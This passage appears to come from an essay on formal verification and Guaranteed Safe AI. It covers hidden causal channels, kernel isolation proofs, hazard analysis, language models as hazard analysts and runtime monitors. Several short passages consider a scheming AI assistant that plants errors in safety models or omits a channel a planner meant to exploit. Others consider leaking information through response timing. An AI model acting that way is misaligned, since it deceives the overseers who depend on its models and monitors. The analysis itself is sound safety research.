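A balance can only detect a leak larger than the error in the meters. If the meters are accurate to 1 per cent, a leak of up to 20 kW from the reactor's 2 MW can go undetected. In the cooling loop, 20 kW would hardly matter because it warms the water by only 0.1 K, but it would warm a one-tonne tank of water by 17 K an hour. The harm from a leak therefore depends on where it goes, which the balance doesn't measure.

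Mass balances have the same weakness. A weighing error of 1 per cent is 10,000 parts per million, thousands of times larger than an impurity of a few parts per million, so weighing would be a poor way to find a contaminant like the one in valsartan. Signals are even harder to find this way, because a control signal of 5 volts and 10 milliamps carries only a twentieth of a watt but can start a 2 MW reactor.

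Prices and beliefs don't obey a conservation law, but researchers have built port-based models of economies. In one that Muñoz-Arias describes, the product of flow and effort is a flow of money. In another, a pricing algorithm runs alongside a power grid, and the "energy" is physical energy in the grid but an abstract function in the market. The mathematics of joining components still works, and researchers can use it to prove that the combined system is stable.

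Such models can't be used to find a missing port in the way the reactor's balance can. In the standard equations for foxes and rabbits, for example, a certain combination of the two populations stays constant. If the combination changes in a count of real animals, the equations must be wrong somewhere, but there is no reason to think the missing amount went anywhere. For epidemics, opinions and supply chains, Muñoz-Arias lists open port-based models only among the field's speculative projects.

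### Partitions and the seL4 kernel

Engineers can build a system so that a causal channel can't exist, instead of looking for one. A no-flow relation such as "the reactor's load does not influence the store" is then true by construction.

Aircraft computers are a well-developed example. Older airliners gave each function its own computer. Newer ones run many functions on shared hardware. Under the avionics standard ARINC 653, this hardware is divided into partitions, each with its own region of memory and fixed slots in a repeating schedule. John Rushby's *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (1999) set the benchmark that a fault should spread no further than it would if every function had a separate processor and dedicated lines for its messages.

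Suppose the schedule repeats every 100 milliseconds and the program that monitors the store has a 20-millisecond slot. The monitor never waits more than 80 milliseconds for its turn, however busy the other programs are. In an ordinary queue, like the one for the maintenance crew, the wait would grow without limit as the others got busier. But fixed slots can waste capacity. If the monitor needs only 5 milliseconds, the processor sits idle for the other 15.

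Researchers have gone further with seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the program that controls access to a computer's memory and processor). *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) proved that the kernel's code, about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. *seL4: From General Purpose to a Proof of Information Flow Enforcement* (Murray et al., 2013) then proved that a suitably configured seL4 enforces a policy about which partitions may pass information to which. The policy amounts to a set of no-flow relations, and the machine-checked proof covers the kernel's actual code.

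The 2013 proof covers information that passes through the kinds of storage in its model, such as memory and registers, and assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled. It does not cover information that passes through timing. Programs that share a processor also share its caches, small fast memories that hold recently used data, so one program's activity can change how long another takes. The model has no caches and no clock, so running time is a hidden variable.

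*Time Protection: The Missing OS Abstraction* (Ge et al., 2019) proposes a remedy for leaks through timing. When the processor switches partitions, the kernel clears the caches that the partitions use in turn, and it pads the switch to a fixed length so that the time spent clearing doesn't leak information. Caches that several cores use at once can't be cleared this way, so each partition gets its own section of them. The kernel must be able to clear or divide everything that affects timing, and processors often don't allow this.

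*Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems* (Sison et al., 2023) later proved that time protection works in a generic model of an operating system, but did not prove it for seL4's own code. Each of these results added to the list of covered quantities. Researchers could extend it because people design processors and can, at least in principle, look up what is inside them.

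### Isolating a building

The company could give the store a cooling loop of its own. Heat from the reactor can then no longer reach the store through a shared pipe, but it might still reach it through the river. Suppose both loops draw from the river and return water to it, the reactor's outlet is upstream of the store's intake, and 1,000 kg of water flows past every second. A load of 2 MW warms the river by

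2,000,000 / (1,000 × 4186) ≈ 0.5 K,

about a twentieth of the warming in the shared loop. In a dry summer the flow might fall to 100 kg a second. The warming would then be 4.8 K, almost all of the 5 K that the chiller can tolerate. The separate loop weakens the channel without closing it, and how much it weakens it depends on the river, which the engineers may have treated as constant.

Isolating the maintenance crew is simpler but more expensive. If the store had its own crew and its faults kept them busy 10 per cent of the time, the mean repair time would be 1 / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 1.1 hours, whatever happened at the reactor. But the crew would have nothing to repair for 90 per cent of their paid time. The company shared the crew to avoid that, so a planner looking for savings would probably suggest sharing again.

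No such partition is available for the price of feed, short of leaving the market.

### Proving safety for a whole range

When engineers can't measure or isolate a quantity, they can over-approximate it, so that the proof covers a range of values. Suppose the store team replaces "the water is at 20 °C" with "the water is between 5 and 35 °C". The proof then fails, because the chiller can't keep the store cold when the water is above 25 °C.

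After seeing this failure, the team can add "cooling water at most 25 °C" to the contract's assumptions, which someone else must then guarantee when the contracts are composed. On the shared loop, that limits the reactor to about 1.05 MW. Or the team can buy a chiller that works with water at up to 35 °C, which would keep the medicines cold with the reactor at 2 MW even if nobody ever learned about the loop. The team found the problem without having to think of the reactor, by varying a value that the model held constant. A program could try the same with every constant in the model.

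Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the method by distinguishing accuracy from exactness. The claim that a temperature is below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact, and it may be all that a safety proof needs. In a more ambitious example, she argues that one can show a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by checking each of the virus's proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This check is conservative, so it would also rule out some helpful gene therapies.

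The range still has to be right. Water at 35 °C corresponds to 15 K of warming, or a load of 3.1 MW, and a larger reactor would break the new assumption just as the old one broke the assumption of 20 °C. The method also works only on quantities already in the model. If no model includes dust from the reactor's feed, nobody can widen its range.

One way around this is to bound the effect instead of the cause. The store team could add an unexplained flow of heat into the cold rooms, anywhere from zero to 10 kW, and prove that the chiller can handle any flow in that range. The proof would then cover dust, a door left open and channels nobody has thought of, as long as together they add no more than 10 kW of heat. But the team would need a basis for choosing 10 kW, and its records only cover loads up to 1 MW.

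Wide ranges also use up safety margins quickly. If ten influences could each warm the water by up to 0.5 K, the worst case is 5 K, which leaves the chiller no margin. If the influences were independent and each typically shifted the temperature by 0.5 K in either direction, their typical combined effect would be only 0.5 × √10 ≈ 1.6 K, but a verifier that can't assume independence has to allow for the full 5 K. If every quantity could take any value, so could the store's temperature, and the verifier couldn't prove anything.

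Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, thinks the method ends up here in practice. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he calls the claim that useful, sound over-approximations are feasible "risible" and asks for a demonstration instead of more papers. His objection seems too strong for a chiller, where a range of water temperatures led directly to a useful limit, but it is harder to answer when the quantity being approximated is what people will do.

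### People and Knightian uncertainty

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we can put a probability on each outcome, from uncertainty, where we can't. Nondeterministic models, which only list what a person might do, treat people's choices as uncertain in Knight's sense.

A planner wants to run the cold store, which supplies 40 hospitals, with 6,000 boxes in stock. If each hospital orders at most 150 boxes a week, total orders can't exceed 6,000, and the verifier can prove that the store won't run out that week. If the limit is 200 boxes, orders could reach 8,000 and the proof fails. Without a limit, no stock is large enough. The store could guarantee the 150-box limit by refusing larger orders, but then a hospital with a real emergency would go without, which is a harm that the specification doesn't cover.

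Sets of probabilities, which researchers call imprecise probability, fall between a bare list of actions and an exact probability. Suppose the store's managers are confident that each hospital has at most a 20 per cent chance of ordering 200 boxes instead of 100, and that none will order more. The store runs out if at least 21 of the 40 hospitals order 200. If the hospitals decide independently, the chance of running out is at most about 5 in a million.

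Nearly all of the apparent safety came from assuming that the hospitals' decisions are independent. If the verifier assumes nothing about how the decisions are connected, it can prove only that the probability of 21 or more hospitals placing the larger order is at most 38 per cent. On average at most 8 hospitals place the larger order. If 21 or more did so with probability p, the average would be at least 21p, so p can't exceed 8/21, or about 38 per cent. No better bound is possible, because there might be an 8/21 chance that some news reaches 21 randomly chosen hospitals and prompts all of them to order more.

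Ammann accepts that the approach is a poor fit for problems that depend on what individuals do, unless their behavior averages out through something like the law of large numbers. She lists supply chains among the good fits. The hospital example shows that a supply chain can be a good or a poor fit, depending on whether its customers react to the same news.

The comments on Ammann's post include a challenge to explain how anyone could over-approximate human psychology. One reader suggests assuming that people are safe from any message shorter than some number of bits, N. This builds on Ammann's proposal to require a proof that the planner's solution is the only correct one. The planner can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit. By comparison, a free choice among 151 reactor loads, from 0.5 to 2 MW in steps of 0.01, can convey up to log₂ 151 ≈ 7.2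 bits.

Nobody knows a safe value for N. The same reader points out that a planner might also convey information through how long it takes to answer, so this guarantee would need its own version of time protection. Limiting the message also doesn't limit the effects of following it. "Run at 2 MW" might be the only solution to the problem as posed, but following it would still spoil the medicines.

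### Models derived from physics

Frozen constants and wrong ranges come from models that people write by hand. At Level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' scale, a proof would connect each model to the laws of physics. They suggest building these models in layers, as scientists do when they explain fluids in terms of molecules and molecules in terms of atoms. The specification would also have to forbid plans that take the system outside the conditions where the laws are known to hold. Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the paper, notes that chip designers already use a stack of models, each justified by the one below.

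Simulating everything from the bottom up is infeasible, since the water that passes through the cooling loop in one second contains about 1.7 × 10²⁷ molecules. But calculating that a 2 MW load warms this water by 9.6 K requires only conservation of energy and the heat capacity of water. A proof from physics can therefore be short when a general law makes most of the detail unnecessary.

At Level 5, where the specification must hold in every possible world, nobody can prove that the store stays below 8 °C, because in some possible worlds it doesn't. "The controller never orders a load above 1 MW" is a better candidate for proof, because it concerns only the controller's output.

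Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that proofs of this kind won't extend to the physical world. Ammann quotes his main objections, which are that any guarantee would apply to simplified and uncertain representations of the world, and that a precise prediction would need detailed data about the world's initial state. Even for the Perseverance spacecraft, which landed on Mars, the proof covered only the onboard software. It didn't show that the spacecraft would land safely, or that a transistor in its computer wouldn't fail.

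In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because someone must now show that the model matches reality. He would rather people spent the time asking directly what could go wrong. He adds that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated, and says scientists can't yet explain about 40 per cent of the RNA in humans.

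The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that the known basic laws of physics are complete for everyday purposes. Dalrymple and colleagues cite him for the view that quantum gravity, for instance, appears irrelevant to today's AI systems. If Carroll is right, no plan for a chemical plant will depend on an undiscovered force.

That can be true without answering Dickson or Hatfield-Dodds. Nobody can calculate what human RNA does from the laws of physics, and those laws don't include facts about the site, such as where the pipes run or how warm the cooling water is. A model of the store could follow from physics with complete rigour and still start by assuming that the cooling water is at 20 °C. Ammann's reply to the demand for initial data is to use ranges, which works if the modeller knows that the water temperature needs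 one.

Physics can help in finding such facts. As far as anyone knows, physical influences can't skip the space between two places, so anything that affects the store from outside must cross its boundary. A team could walk round the building and list everything that crosses: water, electricity, air, heat through the walls, vibration, radio signals, vans and people. This is a better starting point than trying to list everything that might matter. The last few entries are harder to deal with, because physical measurements would barely distinguish a person who brings in a rumour from one who doesn't.

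Using many models at once runs into the same limit. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* points out that a probabilistic bound on harm by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues already assumes an adequate world model. Suppose a verifier weighs 1,000 equally plausible models of the store, only one of which includes the loop. The store's temperature records stop at 1 MW, so all the models fit them equally well. The verifier therefore estimates a 0.1 per cent risk at 2 MW. If none of the models includes the loop, it estimates zero risk.

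The two sides are closer on one of the most disputed examples, machines that make DNA. Hatfield-Dodds understood Omohundro and Max Tegmark to want machines that prove each sequence harmless to humans, which he said would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology. In the discussion of Ammann's post, Omohundro replies that they meant something much simpler, in which a board of experts approves a list of safe sequences and the machine provably makes nothing else. That proof needs no model of the human body, but the experts still have to be right about the list.

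### Would a dangerous planner show that good models are possible?

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that adequate world models must be possible, because an AI system that reliably carries out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world. People who doubt that such models can exist also have to answer this argument.

One weak point is the inference from an agent's reliability to its ability to predict. An agent that can try again needs much less foresight than one that has to be right the first time. If each attempt independently has a 50 per cent chance of working, and failures do little harm, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9 per cent. The agent is highly reliable, even though a prediction that any particular attempt will work would be right only half the time. A verifier that must approve a plan before anyone carries it out can't wait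 to see whether the plan fails and then try another.

The planner and the verifier also need to predict different things. To get the most out of the reactor, a planner has to predict the reactor's output, which it can do very well without knowing anything about the store, the river or the villages that need clean water. Even a planner that is trying to cause harm needs only one method that works, whereas the verifier has to rule out every harmful method.

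The argument does have some force when a planner reliably achieves difficult things on the first attempt across many fields. It must then know a good deal about how those fields interact, and people could try to get that knowledge into the verifier's models. Ammann hopes AI assistants will suggest parts of a model and produce surprising counterexamples, so that human experts notice what they have left out. Dickson expects AI to help more with proofs than with modelling and specification, where he sees the greatest challenges. Ammann doesn't want modelling fully automated, partly because a scheming assistant could introduce errors on purpose. An assistant that shared the planner's aims might leave out the channel the planner meant to use.

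### Physical limits on what a plan can do

A circuit breaker trips when the current is too high, no matter what the software is doing. In *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, Young (2025) proposes building more hardware limits of this kind to restrict a machine's speed, force and reach independently of its software.

Young argues that no written specification can fully capture an idea like harm. Young measures, in bits, how much of the uncertainty about whether something is harmful a specification removes. For example, if half of all cases are harmful and the specification classifies 90 per cent of cases correctly, with errors equally likely in both directions, it removes 0.53 of the 1 bit of uncertainty. Young's theorem is that the fraction removed is always below 1 for an ambiguous concept that lies outside the system. Standard information theory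 shows only that the fraction can't exceed 1, so the stronger claim depends on assuming that no specification settles every case. That assumption is plausible for harm, but it is close to the theorem's conclusion.

The case for hardware limits doesn't depend on the theorem. Suppose the engineers fit a mechanical stop to the reactor's feed valve so that the load can't go above 1 MW. The loop then warms by at most 4.8 K. The stop also limits the dust, the extra work for the maintenance crew and the size of the feed order, because all of these grow with the load. Nobody has to list these channels or even know they exist, which is an advantage over methods that start from a list.

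But the stop limits only how much the plan heats the water. If the intake water is at 22 °C in a hot summer, a 1 MW load brings it to 26.8 °C and the medicines spoil anyway. A switch that cut the load whenever the water reached 25 °C would prevent this, but only an engineer who already knew about the loop would install one. The stop also doesn't affect channels that don't depend on the load. For example, a planner could still cut the store's stock of medicine and set off a rush of orders.

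Young's framework is still conceptual, but its simplest parts are ordinary engineering. According to *open questions in physical ai safety*, existing methods already handle limits on a robot's force and joint movements well, and these limits mostly don't depend on which AI model is in control. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) extends the idea beyond hardware. It treats limits on an AI system's computing power, memory, information and authority as design choices, and proposes building larger systems from limited agents joined through explicit interfaces.

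Protective devices can also create new causal channels. For example, when data centres in Northern Virginia switched to backup power, they raised the voltage on the grid they shared. If a hundred sites on one grid each have a protective limit, those limits also need a contract that covers what happens to the grid when they all trip at once.

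## Finding undeclared channels by hazard analysis, experiment and monitoring

A verifier that reads only the contracts can't tell whether the reactor and the store share a cooling loop. People can find out by looking at the pipes, by changing the reactor's load and measuring what happens at the store, or by watching both buildings while the plan runs.

### Zonal and common-cause analysis

Aircraft engineers usually analyse each system from its schematic, which shows how the parts connect but not where they sit. *On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* (Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt, 2014) points out that this doesn't sufficiently cover the effects of physical installation, especially where space is tight. In a zonal analysis, engineers divide the aircraft into zones and examine everything in a zone together, whichever system it belongs to.

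Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, define a zonal hazard as an unsafe interaction between systems that arises from their spacing. A system may be low-risk in isolation but hazardous next to another, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Zonal Hazard Analysis*, which uses a fuel tank as its example. On the TWA Flight 800 aircraft, the air-conditioning units sat directly under the centre fuel tank.

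Zonal analysis is one of three parts of common-cause analysis, the search for single causes that defeat several safeguards at once. In the other two, engineers trace particular events, such as a fire or a burst tyre, through the whole aircraft, and look for errors in design, manufacture or maintenance that identical components share. Suppose the store has two chillers and each fails on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day once in a million days. But if the chillers share cooling water that is too warm on one day in 10,000, they fail together about 100 times as often.

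SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) contains the current guidelines for this work and states that the same processes may suit many other applications. At the chemical site, an inspector who walked through each zone would probably find the cooling loop, and would find the dust if the reactor was running hard that day. They would not find the price of feed or the hospitals' ordering habits, because neither depends on where anything is.

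### HAZOP and STPA

*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) defines a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, as a structured examination of a planned or existing process to find problems that could endanger people or equipment or disrupt operation. A team goes through the plant's drawings pipe by pipe, combining quantities such as flow, temperature and composition with guide words: "no", "more", "less", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" and "other than". For every combination that makes sense, the team writes down possible causes, consequences and existing safeguards.

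For the pipe that brings cooling water to the store, combining "more" with "temperature" gives "hotter cooling water". The team then has to list causes, and can trace the shared loop on the drawing back to the reactor. "As well as", applied to the composition of a drug ingredient, means something extra is present. Those words might have led the valsartan company's chemists to consider what their new solvent could turn into.

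A plant with 40 pipes, five quantities and seven guide words has 1,400 possible deviations. These form almost a million pairs, so teams normally consider one deviation at a time. They can therefore miss harm from two changes that are each tolerable, such as two plans that each give the maintenance crew moderate extra work. A team that studied only the reactor could also find nothing wrong with a load of 2 MW, because the reactor's contract allows that load and it therefore isn't a deviation there.

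Nancy Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the losses that people want to prevent. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) explains that traditional methods were meant to predict accidents caused by failed components, whereas STPA also covers unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. The reactor and the chiller in the running example both work correctly.

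The analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls each process. They then consider four ways in which each control action could be unsafe:

- nobody gives it when it is needed;
- someone gives it when it does harm;
- it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
- it stops too soon or goes on too long.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) stresses that an action is unsafe only in a particular context. So the analysts then trace how the controller could issue an unsafe action, or how a correct action could fail to take effect.

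At the site, one entry would read "the planner sets the load to 2 MW while the store depends on the same water". The planner might do this because its model fixes the water at 20 °C. STPA has a better chance of finding this than a HAZOP of the reactor alone, because the analysts start from spoiled medicines and work back to the causes. They can also treat people as controllers, so the diagram can include the hospital pharmacists. But someone has to know about the loop, or suspect it, to write "while the store depends on the same water".

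### Kemmerer's shared resource matrix

Computer-security engineers have a similar problem with programs that must not communicate but may still pass information through something nobody thinks of as data, such as whether a file is locked. Kemmerer's *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983) sets out a procedure for finding these covert channels, and it applies to the cooling loop with little change.

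The analyst first lists every attribute of every shared resource as a row and every operation as a column, then writes M where an operation can modify an attribute and R where the operation depends on it. The version below also includes the declared quantities.

| Attribute | Set the load | Run the reactor | Cool the store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor load | M | R | |
| Temperature of the water reaching the store | | M | R |
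| Power to the store | | | R |
| Store temperature | | | R, M |

Only a row with both an M and an R can carry an influence. The water temperature row has both, under different buildings, so it is a candidate channel.

The next step adds indirect dependences. Cooling the store depends on the water temperature. Running the reactor modifies that temperature and depends on the load, so cooling the store also depends on the load. The analyst therefore enters an R in the top row of the last column, which shows that setting the load can affect the store. The analyst repeats this step until it adds nothing new. A program can also do this.

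Someone then has to judge each candidate. Kemmerer dismisses a candidate if the two programs are allowed to communicate anyway, if it carries no useful information, or if a program could only send a message to itself. In his worked example, a small file system with eight operations, four of the 28 entries he lists were potential covert channels. For the site, the corresponding reasons would be that a contract already covers the influence, that the effect is too small to matter, or that a component affects only itself. None of these reasons applies to the water at 2 MW.

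Finally, Kemmerer estimates how many bits per second a channel could carry, so that the designer can decide whether to block it, add noise to it or ignore it. The equivalent figure for the loop is 4.8 K of warming per megawatt, and the chiller can tolerate 5 K. Adding noise would not help, because medicines spoil when the water is too warm, even if the warming is random.

A covert channel also needs a receiver that can detect the change and coordinate with the sender, and Kemmerer discards candidates that have no such scenario. Harm to the medicines requires no coordination, so a safety engineer has to keep some entries that a security engineer could cross out.

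Kemmerer says the method isn't guaranteed to find every channel. When he moved from an English description of the file system to a formal one, he found an attribute that was missing from the first matrix. The finished code could contain more channels. For example, the list of programs reading a file has limited room in a real computer, so one program could signal to another by filling it up. Likewise, a matrix for the site based on the contracts would have no row for the water, and one based on the pipe plans would include the water but leave out the maintenance crew.

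Haigh, Kemmerer and colleagues (1987) applied the matrix and a second technique to the design of a real secure computer, the Honeywell Secure Ada Target. The second technique was based on noninterference, the requirement that one user's actions not affect what another user can observe. The team found strengths and weaknesses in both techniques and drew up criteria for a better tool.

### Language models as hazard analysts

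All these methods take a lot of expert time, so researchers have tried giving the work to large language models. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, used them to produce about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes for one process. Few companies' HAZOP studies are available, so they could not check the rows against industrial practice. Instead, they compared workflows with one another and asked experts.

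In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-4o, the same plant diagram and compared their worksheets with one written by experts. All four scored over 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' worksheet, yet only 19 to 37 per cent of their scenarios were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, of which at most about 13 can have been valid. The safeguards the models proposed were mostly procedures for people to follow.

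GPT-4o is now an old model, but newer ones have related weaknesses. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFARI*, collected 3,000 cases from real car-safety projects and set aside 1,000 of them for testing nine models, including GPT-5.5. Every case concerned a car that produces drive force nobody asked for, and the cases differed in things like the road, the weather, the speeds and the traffic. With a few solved cases in the prompt, every model was nearly perfect at naming the people at risk. But on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well the described chain of events fitted the scenario, the best score was 0.2. (Another language model did the grading, and its scores agreed well with those of certified engineers on a sample of 180 outputs.)

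The models also had to classify each risk by the car industry's standard. The best score was 0.261 on macro-F1, which weights rare and common classes equally and has a maximum of 1. Telling the models to reason step by step made their classifications more lenient. They put 41 per cent of the cases that needed special safety requirements into the class that needs none, up from 15 per cent without that instruction.

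Wu and colleagues traced many of the models' failures in describing hazards to scenario details the models had left out. This makes using models to describe hazards a less promising way to find undeclared channels, because only a detail about the pipes makes 2 MW dangerous at one site and harmless at another.

How well language models perform STPA depends on how much structure people supply. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and colleagues, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Gemini, working unaided, both failed to use systems thinking or to build on their own earlier answers. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports high accuracy when models complete separate tasks within a software tool, tested on analyses of real systems by engineers and researchers.

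In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that creates a slot for every combination of controller, control action and type of unsafe action. A language model must fill each slot with a hazard or explain why none applies. With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. But the list is complete only relative to the control diagram, which the language model draws freely at an earlier step. If the diagram omits a cooling loop, the model can fill every slot and still miss that loop's hazards. The experiments measured how far the tool's output reflected a set of safety principles, so they don't show how many real hazards it found.

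Language models, like HAZOP teams, have difficulty with combinations of deviations. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (2026) found that models reliably compared a single sensor reading with its limit, but gave no precautionary warning when several readings were raised at once.

Giving a model records of past incidents introduces its own bias. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) bases its scenarios on voluntary reports from people in aviation. These favour hazards that occurred, that somebody noticed and that people survived. A channel that no plan has yet used can't appear in them. The paper recommends using its tool to supplement the methods in ARP4761A, not replace them.

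A language model that misses more channels than a human team can still be useful as a second reader. Suppose the team misses 30 per cent of the channels at a site and the model misses 60 per cent. If their misses are independent, both miss only 18 per cent. If the model finds only channels that the team also finds, the figure stays at 30 per cent. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that evaluations should measure this joint performance, and that the errors are likely to be largely uncorrelated because people miss hazards through tiredness, limited attention and getting used to them. That seems right for textbook hazards that a tired inspector overlooks, but it is less convincing for channels that nobody has written about, since the model learned from what people wrote.

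The second reader also adds work. If an engineer spends three minutes checking each of 200 generated rows and 30 per cent are valid, the review takes ten hours and the engineer discards 140 rows.

### Disturbing one component and measuring the others

An experiment can reveal a channel nobody has thought of, if it affects something the experimenters measure. At the site, they could toss a coin each morning to decide whether to run the reactor at 0.5 or 1 MW, then compare all the store's readings at the two loads. Operators tend to reduce the load in hot weather, so the ordinary records mix the effects of load and weather, but a coin toss doesn't depend on the weather. Zou (2026) makes a similar point in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. A model that predicts well from past data may still be wrong about what happens when someone deliberately changes a condition,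 and safety cases often depend on predicting the effects of such changes.

The store's temperature would be the same at both loads, since the chiller keeps up. But the chiller would use more electricity at 1 MW, because the water is 2.4 K warmer. Suppose it uses 1 kW more, and its consumption also varies from day to day by about 2 kW (one standard deviation) for other reasons. After 72 days at each load, the standard error of the difference would be 2 × √(2/72) ≈ 0.33 kW, a third of the effect, so the experimenters would very probably notice the increase. A thermometer in the pipe would have shown the warming on the first day, but only someone who suspected the loop would have put one there.

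Other effects happen only occasionally. If an effect occurs in a fraction p of trials, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If an effect does not occur in 300 trials, its rate is at most about 1 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent takes 3,000 trials without the effect.

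The formula is easy to misuse. If the experimenters run ten trials a day for 30 days, and the effect depends on the weather, they may have only 30 independent trials and a limit of about 10 per cent, instead of 300 trials and a limit of 1 per cent. Even if all 300 trials are independent, the limit doubles to 2 per cent if the instruments catch the effect only half the time.

The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions that the experimenters tested. Three hundred uneventful days at loads between 0.5 and 1 MW put no limit on what happens at 2 MW, and a planner searching for the highest score may well choose that load. Physics can sometimes predict what happens outside the tested range. The water warms in proportion to the load, so measurements below 1 MW are enough to predict 29.6 °C at 2 MW, and the chiller's manual may give the limit of 25 °C.

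The effect of extra work on the maintenance crew is harder to detect by experiment. When the crew is busy 60 per cent of the time, one more percentage point of work delays the average repair by only about four minutes. Individual repair times vary by hours, so the experimenters would need roughly 12,000 repairs at each workload to see the difference. With fewer, they would reasonably conclude that the extra work doesn't matter, and would miss the long delays it causes once the crew is almost fully busy.

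Disturbing components one at a time also misses effects that occur only when several are disturbed together. Ten components can be tested singly in ten tests, but they form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations of one or more.

It helps to test the plan that the planner has chosen. The company could run the reactor at 2 MW for a few days with bottles of water in the store instead of medicines. If the plan heats the store, the bottles will warm up, whether the cause is the loop, the dust or something nobody has named. This kind of test works when the harm appears quickly and something cheap can stand in for whatever it damages. But a trial order for feed would itself move the price, and a trial cut in the store's stock could itself set off the hospitals' rush of orders.

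### ModelPlex: a monitor with a proof

The remaining option is to start the plan and stop it if the world departs from the model. Ammann lists run-time monitoring among the aims of ARIA's programme. As an extra layer of defence, it would check incoming observations against the mathematical model and flag anomalies that might affect safety. She also describes control systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, with one certificate covering the three together.

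A proof about a model covers the real system only as far as the model is adequate (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) developed a way to check the model's adequacy during operation. Their monitors come with a proof that the model's guarantee applies to the real system as long as the system complies with the monitor.

Write α for one step of the model, in which the controller makes a decision and the physics then runs for a moment. Write S for the safety property. Before the system starts, engineers find a condition J, called an invariant, and prove that

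- J holds at the start;
- if J holds, it still holds after every possible run of α;
- if J holds, so does S.

While the system runs, the monitor takes the measured states x before a step and x⁺ after it, and checks whether at least one run of α leads from x to x⁺. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives an example in which a quantity x grows at the rate x² + x. A reading of 2 followed by 3 fits this model, but 2 followed by 1 doesn't, because x can't fall.

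Suppose J holds before a step and the monitor finds that the step fits the model. Then the model allows that step, and every step it allows preserves J, so J and S hold afterwards. The same argument covers the next step. Engineers no longer have to assume that the physical system always follows the model, because the monitor checks each step. The check is fast because a proof done in advance reduces it to arithmetic on the sensor readings.

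Bad decisions by the controller are easier to handle than physical behavior that departs from the model. The monitor sits between the controller and the machinery, so a safe fallback action can replace a bad decision before it takes effect. The monitor can detect a departure from the model only from its result. The recovery theorem for this case requires the fallback to act from the start of the violation, but Mitsch and Platzer remark that "there is no way of reverting time".

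Monitors have to act early enough to prevent harm. A car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 metres per second squared needs 75 metres to stop, so an alarm based on the rule "keep at least a foot from other cars" would come too late. The monitor has to check whether the gap is longer than the stopping distance.

### Detection delay and the speed of harm

Suppose a monitor tracks power and store temperature, the variables in the store's contract. When the reactor goes to 2 MW, the store starts to warm while drawing its full 100 kW. The model doesn't allow this, so the monitor detects it, even though it has no information about the loop.

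Whether the alarm comes in time depends on how fast the store warms. Let r be the rate of warming, m the margin before harm, d the deviation that triggers the alarm, and a the time that people need to stop the plan and reverse the warming. They succeed if d/r + a is less than m/r, or in other words if

r < (m − d) / a.

If the store normally sits at 5 °C, m is 3 K. With d = 0.5 K and a = 1 hour, people can cope with warming of up to 2.5 K an hour. If the medicines last twelve hours without cooling, the store warms by about 0.25 K an hour, so the alarm would sound after two hours and leave ten hours to save them. In the flash crash of 2010, the price fell by 1.7 per cent in 15 seconds, and only an automatic pause could act fast enough.

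Lowering d gives earlier alarms but more false ones. A monitor that checks once a minute and is wrong once in 10,000 checks raises a false alarm about once a week, and operators may learn to ignore it.

Something also has to take over after the alarm. Mitsch and Platzer define a fallback as a control action whose result satisfies the monitor again. With water at 29.6 °C, the chiller has no such action, because even at full power it can't do what the model predicts. Someone has to reduce the reactor's load, which the store's controls can't do. Stopping the entire plan works even if no one knows the cause, provided that stopping is safe.

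Stopping the plan doesn't reverse the harm to the hospitals. If the news of the stock cut doubles their orders from 800 to 1,600 boxes a day, the store's 6,000 boxes last less than four days. A monitor could detect the change on the first evening, but the orders would stand even if the cut were cancelled, and new stock that takes a week to arrive would come too late.

### What the sensors cover

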